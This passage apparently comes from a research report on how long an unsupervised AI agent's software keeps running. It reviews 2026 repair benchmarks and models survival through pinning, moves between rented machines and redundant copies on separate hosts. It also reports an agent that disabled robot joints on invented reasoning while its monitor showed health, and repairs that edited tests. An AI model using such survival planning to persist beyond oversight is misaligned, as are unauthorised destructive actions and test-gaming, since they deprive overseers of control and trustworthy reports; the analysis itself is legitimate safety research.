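A repaired program can pass its old tests and still not work. Lin and colleagues took the 34 abandoned Python packages that passed their tests after an AI agent worked on them, installed each one afresh and tried it on realistic tasks. Only 22 worked, while seven failed, for example because the installed package lacked a data file or because its tests had never covered the broken feature. In the remaining five, the package hadn't needed repair or the agent's change had nothing to do with the original failure.

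When the researchers checked the 22 working packages more closely, they found that the repair had introduced a new fault in five. Another five had faults that the repair hadn't caused, and they found no faults in the other 12. So about a quarter of the original 47 abandoned packages ended up with a relevant repair and no known faults.

The 22 repairs introduced five new faults, which gives a rough value of 0.2 for r, the average number of new breaks that each repair causes. The true value for upkeep could be lower, because some of these faults would not stop a program. But one repair added code that hid every error, which could make later faults harder to find.

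Tests can miss a fault, as happened with PyCG, a tool that maps which functions in a program call each other. PyCG crashed immediately with setuptools 82 because pkg_resources was gone. Fixing that exposed a second fault, which appeared when Lin and colleagues offered PyCG to AI agents through an MCP server, a use the package's 29 tests didn't cover. GPT-5.2 produced a repair that handled both faults.

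### Builds that no longer finish

Lin and colleagues gave the agents an environment with the packages already installed. An agent that moves to a new computer may be unable to set up such an environment, because the build can fail. Nourry and Higo found that about 70% of their OSS-Fuzz cases no longer worked. They tried to repair failed builds with a system called RELAY, which can change build scripts and package versions but not the program's own code.

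RELAY shows a language model a few builds that failed in the same way and asks it for a general repair rule. One rule reads the name of a missing version of the Rust compiler from the error message and installs it, which helped repair 22 cases in seven projects. Once a rule has worked, ordinary software can apply it to other builds without a model. If no rule works for a build, an agent tries to repair it individually.

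The rules repaired 30 of 50 failed builds. An agent using Qwen3.8-27B repaired 26, and one using GPT-5.6 Terra repaired 24. Applying the rules first and then an agent would have repaired 39 builds with Qwen or 37 with Terra. The researchers estimated these combined totals from the results of separate runs.

The sample favoured the rules, because they had been part of a successful repair of all 50 builds earlier in the study. The second time, the rules still failed on 20 of the builds. Some of the repairs may have decayed too, or the earlier successes may have been luck. In a separate check of 49 builds that had been repaired with rules, 25 also succeeded without them.

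Nourry and Higo tried the rules on 400 new cases and repaired none, mostly because no rule matched the error. They had already worked through many of the common failures, so these cases were more unusual than average.

Agents did slightly better than rules on unusual failures. On 57 builds that the rules had failed to fix, Qwen3.8 repaired 28.1% and Terra 17.5%. Each agent could run at most five builds per case and had no web access, so it couldn't search for a file that had moved. A limit on how much text the model could process also ended 19 of Terra's 57 runs. On the other hand, the researchers left out builds that needed a file known to be unavailable, which an agent could have repaired only by finding a substitute.

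Terra's repairs cost about $1.45 each, including the cost of failed attempts, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to occasional repairs. A build's age didn't seem to be an obstacle either, since older builds were no harder to repair than newer ones from the same project.

### Moving to a new version of a package

Sometimes an agent can't restore the old version of a package and has to adapt its code to a new one. Two groups tested this in 2026, and both called their set of tasks DepBench.

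In *DepRepair*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a repair method of the same name on 95 real updates to ten popular packages, such as the web framework Vue's move from version 2 to 3. A model first condenses the release notes into a short list of changes. The method then finds where the project uses the changed features and adds advice for that type of change. GPT-5.5 used this information to write each repair in one attempt, without running the program, and succeeded in 89.5% of cases.

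The model accounts for most of the performance, since Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 87.4% without any release notes. Giving Codex the full release notes lowered its score to 73.7%. The type of change mattered more, as GPT-5.5 with DepRepair fixed all 23 cases where developers had mainly moved features to new locations, but only 65% of those where they had redesigned how the package worked.

All ten of DepRepair's failures with GPT-5.5 were empty patches, meaning the model changed nothing. Yang and colleagues say that models often wrongly conclude the code is still compatible. However, their counts for other methods are inconsistent. They list 21 empty patches for Codex, which would leave at most 74 successes, but they report 83.

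*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 203 updates from a much wider range of packages. In each case, a bot had proposed the update and a person then had to fix the code. The agents had an hour and could run the program and read documentation, but they couldn't see the tests used to judge their work. GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI did best, completing 49.3% of the tasks. Written advice to consult the migration guide, search the whole project for affected code and test the result raised this to 56.7%. In the main experiment, 65 tasks were not completed by any of the ten systems.

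Both groups tested Codex with GPT-5.5, which scored 87.4% on the popular packages and 48.8% on the wider range. The model had probably seen many examples of the popular updates in its training data. An agent's own software is likely to include both popular and obscure packages, so the lower score may be a better guide to how well the agent could repair it.

But it may be too pessimistic about keeping an old program running. One task updated the query engine of the ArcadeDB database. The new engine gave an error when certain numbers became too large, whereas the old one had returned a result. Two agents added code to keep the old behaviour and failed because the hidden test required the error. Somebody who only wanted the database to keep working as before might have preferred their version.

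The most common failure that would matter to any user was an incomplete repair, which Luo and colleagues found in 36.5% of failed attempts. One project used a package whose developers had changed the number type of its identifiers. Two agents switched to the new type in one part of the project but converted the numbers back to the old type in another.

### When the error doesn't name its cause

A compile error usually gives the file, the line and the name of the missing function, so the agent knows where to start and can compile again to check its fix. When a function still exists but behaves differently, the agent has much less information, and the failure may appear somewhere else.

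Chen, Bi and colleagues, who also wrote the review of breaking changes cited earlier, collected 100 updates of this kind in *Who Broke Me?* (2026). In one, a chatbot for choosing coffee shops used the `sample` function from the lodash package to pick three random venues. After an update, the function ignored the number three and returned a single venue. The chatbot then stored an empty list, and six tests failed with messages that didn't mention lodash.

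An agent without extra help kept editing a different function until it ran out of steps. The researchers' method, BBCFixer, runs the failing test with the old and new versions of the package and records what each call to the package returns. It gives the agent the most relevant difference, along with the related package code. With this help, the agent identified the cause within five steps and fixed it by changing one line. An unsupervised agent could use the same method if it had kept the old version of the package.

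Two inexpensive models were tested on all 100 cases. Qwen3-coder succeeded in 49.7% of attempts without help and 58.0% with BBCFixer, while GLM-4.5-Air succeeded in 60.0% without help and 67.3% with BBCFixer. In about two-thirds of the failures without help, the agent never identified the function whose behaviour had changed. Most of the time it didn't look at the updated package's code or documentation.

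These scores are far below the 100% for moved features, which suggests that agents fix visible errors far more often than changes in behaviour. But Chen and colleagues used older and weaker models than Yang and colleagues, which must explain some of the gap. The Java projects allow a fairer comparison. GPT-5.2 repaired 87% of the projects that wouldn't compile and 66% of those that compiled but failed their tests. Without its edits to the tests, the figures are about 73% and 70%.

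The kind of error may matter less when an agent has failing tests to work from, as the agents in the Java experiment did. A change that no test detects is more dangerous, because the agent has no reason to look for a fault.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Most of the models in these studies were already out of date by November 2026.

| Study | Task | Main models and release dates | Best single result |
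|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 193 Python projects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 51.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 95 updates to popular packages | GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 89.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | 203 updates to varied packages | GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 49.3%, or 56.7% with advice |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 changes in behaviour | qwen3-coder and GLM-4.5-Air (July 2025) | 67.3% |
| Nourry and Higo | 57 builds that rules couldn't fix | Qwen3.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra (mid-2026) | 28.1% |

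METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*, so it needed longer ones as models improved. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. The figure had been about one hour in March 2025, and it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

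At that pace, the time horizon would have grown about eightfold in the 11 months after GPT-5.2 came out. The best models of November 2026 would therefore probably beat most of the scores in the table, although nobody has published their results on the same repair tests.

A longer time horizon doesn't guarantee reliable repairs, because it only requires success half the time. In the study of changed behaviour, qwen3-coder without help fixed 68 of the 100 cases at least once in three attempts, but only 33 all three times. Repeated attempts help if the agent has good tests for checking whether a repair worked. More capable models don't always help. Nourry and Higo tried GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model than Terra, on 12 difficult builds. It repaired four, each of which at least one other model had also repaired.

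### Finding faults without being told

*Octopus Protocol* (Simeon, Wei and Fan, 2026) describes one of the few systems that have found and repaired faults without a person pointing them out. A coding agent writes programs that control cameras, a robot arm and other devices. A background program, or daemon, then starts the agent every few minutes to read the logs and repair any problems. The main tests used Gemini 3 Flash, a small model from December 2025.

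On one computer, the camera library OpenCV installed without an error, but every camera tool then failed because part of the library was missing. The agent found the errors in the log during the daemon's first check. It attributed them to a conflict between two versions of the library, reinstalled one version and restarted the server. The camera worked again 58 seconds after the agent detected the fault, with no human involved.

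Nobody had planted the fault, which makes this better evidence than a prepared test. But the case was fairly easy, because the log contained an explicit error message and the daemon's instructions to the agent included looking for faults and reinstalling missing packages.

The agent also dealt with a less obvious fault, in which a server wrote its log to a file that the daemon didn't read. The agent noticed that expected entries were missing and concluded that the server was crashing, but it needed five rounds of repair. Simeon and colleagues list 33 repair episodes. They don't know how many faults the daemon missed, so we can't estimate from these episodes what share of breaks an agent would repair.

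### Repairing the software that the agent runs on

None of these tests required the agent to repair the model or the software connecting the model to its tools. The Octopus daemon fixed programs that the agent had written, while the model ran on another company's servers. If the broken package had been one the daemon needed to contact the model, the agent could not have read the log or reinstalled anything.

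Ordinary software can handle the simplest of these failures. For example, the Octopus daemon restarts a dead server without calling the model. A second agent on another computer might handle harder ones, but none of these studies tested that.

### Weeks and months of upkeep

In Octopus's longest unattended run, which lasted 11 hours and 17 minutes, the agent's repairs eventually made things worse. One motor in the robot arm was getting hot, so the agent sensibly limited how hard the motor could work. Over the next two and a half hours, the agent kept tightening the limits and inventing worse explanations, including broken gears and a risk of fire. It then disabled three of the arm's joints. The daemon reported that everything was healthy, because the joints that could have reported a fault were off.

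Simeon and colleagues blame the written summary that the agent passed from one check to the next. Each check added new conclusions, and nothing removed the old ones. They suggest requiring the agent to support every claim with a current measurement and to ask a human before doing anything irreversible, though an unsupervised agent would have no human to ask.

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over longer periods by replaying several weeks of real news, prices and social media posts on a simulated clock. The eight models had tasks such as sending a daily digest or watching for a price change. One agent using a Claude Haiku model sent its digests properly for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver the rest on the last day. When predicting which Reddit posts would become popular, agents often chose at the start how long to sleep between checks and kept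 to it even when the results were poor.

None of the tasks involved repairing software, and the researchers used only fairly cheap models. The agents' own software also didn't have weeks to decay, because the weeks were simulated. The failures still matter for upkeep, since an agent that sleeps for three weeks could miss a shutdown notice or an expiring certificate.

Recurring timers prevented some of these lapses. On two tasks that involved using websites, agents did better when timers woke them than when they decided after each step how long to sleep. With timers, even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weaker models, sent every daily digest on time.

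## How long an unsupervised agent's software would keep running

Nobody has measured how long an AI agent's software lasts without human upkeep. We can make a rough estimate by splitting the software into parts, matching each part to the most similar software with a measured failure rate, and combining those rates.

### The parts and their closest matches

An agent that runs its own model needs the model's weights, an inference server (the program that loads the weights and answers requests), a driver for the graphics processor (GPU), an operating system and a machine. It also needs the agent program itself, its tools, and working certificates and accounts. An agent that uses a hosted model needs an account with the provider instead of the weights, inference server and GPU.

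*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) lists nine ways long-lived agents fail. Five involve parts of the stack: the model, tools, information sources, credentials and scheduling. Two involve output that has the wrong format or has got worse without an error. The last two, ownership and governance, concern the people responsible for the agent, and an unsupervised agent has none. The paper gives no failure rates. It describes an aerospace company whose legal department had built an agent for sensitive work. Nobody could answer when asked how the staff would find out if the agent stopped working properly.

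| Part | Closest measured group | Half-life or lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights on a local disk | None | Depends on the disk |
| Hosted model | OpenAI's text models | Median of 19 to 20 months |
| Inference server, agent program and local tools, if reinstalled | Docker builds | 4 to 10 years each |
| GPU driver | None | Unknown |
| Operating system and machine | Scientists' web services; Conficker | 7 to 10 years; 2 years |
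| Remote tools | MCP servers | 5 to 17 months each |
| Certificates | Known expiry dates | 200 days for a new public one, if nobody renews it |
| Accounts | None | Unknown |

### Inference servers and GPU drivers

Inference servers change much faster than most of the software in the earlier studies. vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, reached version 0.21 on 15 May 2026, according to its package listing. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) reports that the latest version was 0.29 by September, which works out to a new version about every two weeks. vLLM's *Deprecation Policy* lets developers remove a feature two versions after deprecating it, so at this pace users might get only about a month's notice.

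Some of these changes can prevent new versions of a server from running old weights. The release notes for vLLM *v0.29.0* list ten model designs that the developers removed. Two of them, Cheers and FireRedLID, had been added nine versions earlier, in version 0.20. If an agent using either model had installed the update, the new server would not have run the model, although the old one still would. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the server version that each of its experiments needs, and warns against reusing code written for vLLM 0.11 with version 0.23.

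NVIDIA's Dynamo, which coordinates inference servers, changes at a similar pace. Its *Deprecations* page has 24 entries for the version released on 20 July 2026 and 51 for the next, released 25 days later. Most of the 51 are changes to defaults or behaviour, and many would do no harm, but one component won't start after the update unless somebody adds two new settings. NVIDIA supports upgrades only from one version to the next, so a neglected installation has to go through every version in between.

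None of this affects a server that nobody updates, which would keep its existing bugs but gain no new ones. *RTP-LLM* (2026), a paper on Alibaba's inference server, suggests that a set-up tailored to a few models may be enough for an organisation whose models and hardware don't change. Over about 80 days on one busy cluster, the error rate was below 0.01% of requests on nearly all of the later days. Engineers were fixing bugs throughout, so this figure doesn't show how reliable an unmaintained server would be.

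Replacing a local model is harder than keeping one. Alibaba's engineers changed about 460 lines of their server's code to support one new model, but nearly 25,000 to support another. An agent switching to a better model might also need a much newer server.

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined 929 bugs in five inference servers. Environment problems caused 29% of them, including 98 cases of incompatible versions and 65 of faulty or missing dependencies. Nearly 80% of the environment problems caused a crash, which would stop an agent's model before the agent could attempt a repair. These figures describe reported bugs, so they don't give a yearly failure rate.

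GPU drivers are less likely to break old software. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and programs built with old versions of CUDA keep working on newer drivers, according to NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility*. Programs built with newer versions often fail on older drivers. For example, a program built for CUDA 13 needs driver 580 or later, while one built for CUDA 12 needs only 525. NVIDIA promises a year of fixes for ordinary data-centre drivers and three years for long-term ones, according to its *Driver Lifecycle*, but drivers keep working after support ends.

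When an agent reinstalls its software, the new version may not support its GPU. PyTorch is a library that vLLM and many other AI programs use. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) announced that version 2.15 would have no ready-built packages for CUDA 12, which ends ready-built support for three older generations of GPU. The packages for version 2.14 remain available, so an agent with an old GPU can keep working if it asks for that version by number. If it asks for the latest version, the installation may succeed but leave the GPU unusable.

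### Parts, spares and repairs

If an agent needs n independent parts, each with a half-life of T, their hazard rates add up and the agent has a half-life of T/n. Ten remote tools with a half-life of five months each would have a joint half-life of about two weeks.

If any one of the n parts is enough, the chance that at least one still works after time t is

1 − (1 − 2^(−t/T))ⁿ

If an agent has ten tools, each with a half-life of five months, the chance that at least one still works falls to 50% after about 20 months. So the tools could last 20 months if the agent needs just one of them, but only two weeks if it needs all ten.

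Most agents would be somewhere in between. If an agent needs ten different functions and has two tools for each, the median time until it loses a function is about two months, roughly four times as long as with one tool for each.

The earlier formula for repairs needs an extra term, because some breaks stop the agent before it can repair anything. If hᵣ is the hazard rate from breaks the agent could repair, hₛ is the rate from breaks that stop it, and p is the share of repairable breaks that it fixes in time, then

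h = (1 − p) × hᵣ + hₛ

If no breaks stop the agent itself (hₛ = 0) and it repairs 80% of them (p = 0.8), the hazard rate falls to a fifth of what it would be without repairs, and the expected life is five times as long. If a fifth of all breaks stop the agent and it repairs 80% of the rest, its expected life is only 2.8 times as long. Even if it repaired all the rest, its expected life would be at most five times as long.

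p also depends on how many faults the agent notices. An agent that notices 70% of faults and fixes 80% of those has a p of 0.56 and would last 2.3 times as long if no breaks stopped it. In the repair tests, agents typically fixed about half of the programs they knew were broken, though newer models would probably do better.

### A frozen stack on one machine

The next three cases are illustrations and not forecasts. They combine measurements of other software with guesses about what an agent would need.

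Suppose an agent runs a local model and local tools on one machine, and nobody updates or reinstalls anything. Package updates, registries and model retirements can't affect it. The closest comparisons are scientists' web services, with a half-life of seven to ten years, and the Conficker worm, with a half-life of about two years, although neither needed a GPU or an inference server. Both figures already include losses from broken hardware and machines being switched off, so those don't need separate rates.

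A half-life of two to ten years seems reasonable for this agent's software. The lower half of that range is more likely, because people were maintaining many of the web services.

The biggest factor is how long the machine stays in place with power, as seems to have been the case for Conficker. Better repair skills would help little, because most faults that can stop a single machine also stop the agent. A second complete copy running elsewhere would help more. If the two machines failed independently, the median time until both had stopped would be 1.8 times the median for one machine.

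This range assumes that somebody dealt with the known deadlines, such as expiring certificates, in advance.

### A stack reinstalled at each move

An agent that has to move between rented machines and download its software each time would need to install an inference server, the agent program and a set of local tools. If it pins the main versions, each installation might have a half-life of 4.3 to 10 years, like the Docker builds. Because all three installations have to succeed, their combined half-life would then be 1.4 to 3.3 years.

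The machine could also fail without warning. If it has a half-life of seven years, this risk adds 0.1 a year to the hazard rate and brings the total half-life down to between 1.2 and 2.3 years.

The installation instructions decay however often the agent moves, but an agent that moves less often finds out later. If the agent's first move came after three years, all three installations would still work between 23% and 54% of the time.

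An agent that installs the newest versions each time it moves would do much worse. The earlier example program, with ten dependencies, had a half-life of about five months if it installed every release. If the inference server broke just as often, the half-life would fall to a little over two months. Pinning versions is therefore the most important factor in this case.

Pinning only the main packages may not be enough. In *ProbeID* (2026), researchers had to reinstall four MCP servers during a test of 59 tools. They installed the versions they had recorded, but three tools then behaved differently, possibly because the servers' own dependencies had changed. Saving every installed file would prevent such changes and make the agent's situation closer to that of the frozen stack.

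The agent can also make a failed move much less dangerous by keeping the old machine running until the new one works. It would then still be running if the installation failed, and could repair it. Repairing 80% of failed installations would raise the half-life with pinned versions to between 3.5 and 5 years. Sudden machine failures would then account for at least half of the remaining risk, so further improvements in repair would help less.

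Saved software may not work on the new machine. An old program should work with a newer driver, but not necessarily with a newer GPU. For example, PyTorch's CUDA 12.6 packages for Arm-based Linux machines didn't support NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, but the CUDA 13 packages do.

### A hosted model and ten remote tools

An agent with a hosted model and ten essential remote tools would last the shortest time. Each tool has a half-life of 5 to 17 months, so the set of ten has a half-life of two to seven weeks. The risk of machine failure is too small to matter by comparison.

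The number of essential tools has the largest effect. If the agent needed only three, the half-life would be between about seven weeks and six months. An agent that can search the web in several ways might keep working if one search tool failed, but an agent that sells a service through a single payment tool would have to stop selling if that tool failed.

Repairs also help more here than in the other cases, because the agent can still think after losing a tool. If it could replace 80% of failed tools in time, the half-life would be 2.5 to 8.5 months. Once it can replace more than about 91% to 97% of them, a model shutdown 19 months away becomes a tighter limit than tool failures.

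An agent that switches to a new model before that date can continue, but the new model may handle some of its tasks differently. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) argues that testing each task once doesn't reliably find such changes, because a model's answers vary between attempts. In an experiment it cites, single tests missed 42% of the items where the change was real. The agent would need to repeat its tests many times while it could still go back to the old model.

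| Case | Half-life without repairs | If the agent fixes 80% of repairable breaks | Largest influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen stack on one machine | 2 to 10 years | About the same | How long the machine stays on |
| Reinstalled, main versions pinned | 1.2 to 2.3 years | 3.5 to 5 years | Keeping the old machine during a move |
| Reinstalled, newest versions | 2 to 5 months | 10 to 19 months | Pinning |
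| Hosted model and ten remote tools | 2 to 7 weeks | 2.5 to 8.5 months, if the model remains available | Number of essential tools |

### Checking the estimates

The largest weakness is that none of the samples were of agent stacks. The Docker builds came from ordinary software projects, few of which probably depended on anything that changes as quickly as an inference server, so the estimates for a reinstalled stack could easily be too long.

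The estimate of two to seven weeks for remote tools is probably too short. Many of the servers in the MCP studies were experiments that nobody relied on, and an agent could choose tools that had already lasted a year. The Taverna workflows that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2012 also linked several remote services, and nearly 80% of them failed. If the workflows were two and a half years old on average, that implies a half-life of about 13 months. But scientific services may be more durable than MCP servers, and many workflows probably used fewer than ten services.

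*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) repeated the tool calls from 246 recorded agent tasks on live MCP servers. At most 26% of the calls were broken, counting every unexplained failure as permanent. This is a share of calls, not agents, so it can't be converted into a half-life.

Adding hazard rates also counts some events more than once. In 2026, vLLM made CUDA 13 its default, NVIDIA stopped publishing CUDA 12 images for Dynamo, and PyTorch announced the end of its CUDA 12 packages. An agent that always installed the newest software on an old GPU could run into all three. Because all three result from the move from CUDA 12 to CUDA 13, and the agent can only stop once, adding their rates overstates the risk.

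An agent can also get worse while all its software keeps working. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes agents that lose facts as they repeatedly condense their own notes, even though the model's weights never change. A frozen agent could still be running after five years but no longer remember what it was supposed to do. The half-lives above don't include this memory loss.

### Copies that fail together

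An agent could protect itself from many failures by running several copies. This works best if the copies fail for different reasons, but identical copies share the same bugs, expiry dates and dependencies.

Suppose each copy has a half-life of five years, and some share of its hazard rate comes from causes that would stop every copy at once. The table gives the median time until the last copy stops, assuming nobody replaces lost copies.

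| Share of the hazard rate common to all copies | 2 copies | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 20 years | 36 years |
| 20% | 8 years | 17 years | 25 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| All | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |

If a share c of the risk is common to all copies, the median can't exceed T/c, however many copies there are. When half the risk is common, ten copies already reach the limit of ten years, and another 90 add almost nothing. Automatically replacing lost copies doesn't raise the limit, because a common failure leaves no copy to replace the others.

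Nobody has measured the common share for AI agents, but it could be large. A single host accounted for more than half of the MCP servers that Wang and colleagues could no longer reach after a month. Ten copies of an agent that all relied on that host would have lost their tools together. Wang and colleagues also compare the new version of MCP with an earlier change to TLS, where a few large operators accounted for much of the early adoption. If a few large operators also led the move away from the old version of MCP, many agents would be affected at once.

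Sharing a model can also cause many agents to fail at once. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,436 agent tools, Stein warns that many agents run on the same few models, so one bad update could cause failures in all of them. Stein is mainly concerned about harm to finance and infrastructure, but the risk also applies to upkeep, because when a provider retires a hosted model, every copy that uses it loses it on the same day.

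Copies that use the same model are also likely to fail at the same repairs. Using different models helps, but their failures still overlap. In the tests on old Python projects, 63% of the projects were repaired by at least one of the five systems, compared with about 94% if the systems had failed independently.

An agent can reduce the share of failures that affect all its copies at once by putting the copies on different hosts and updating them one at a time. If an update breaks the first copy, the others can reject the update and repair that copy. Staggered updates don't help with an expired certificate or a retired model, because either one affects every copy on the same date.
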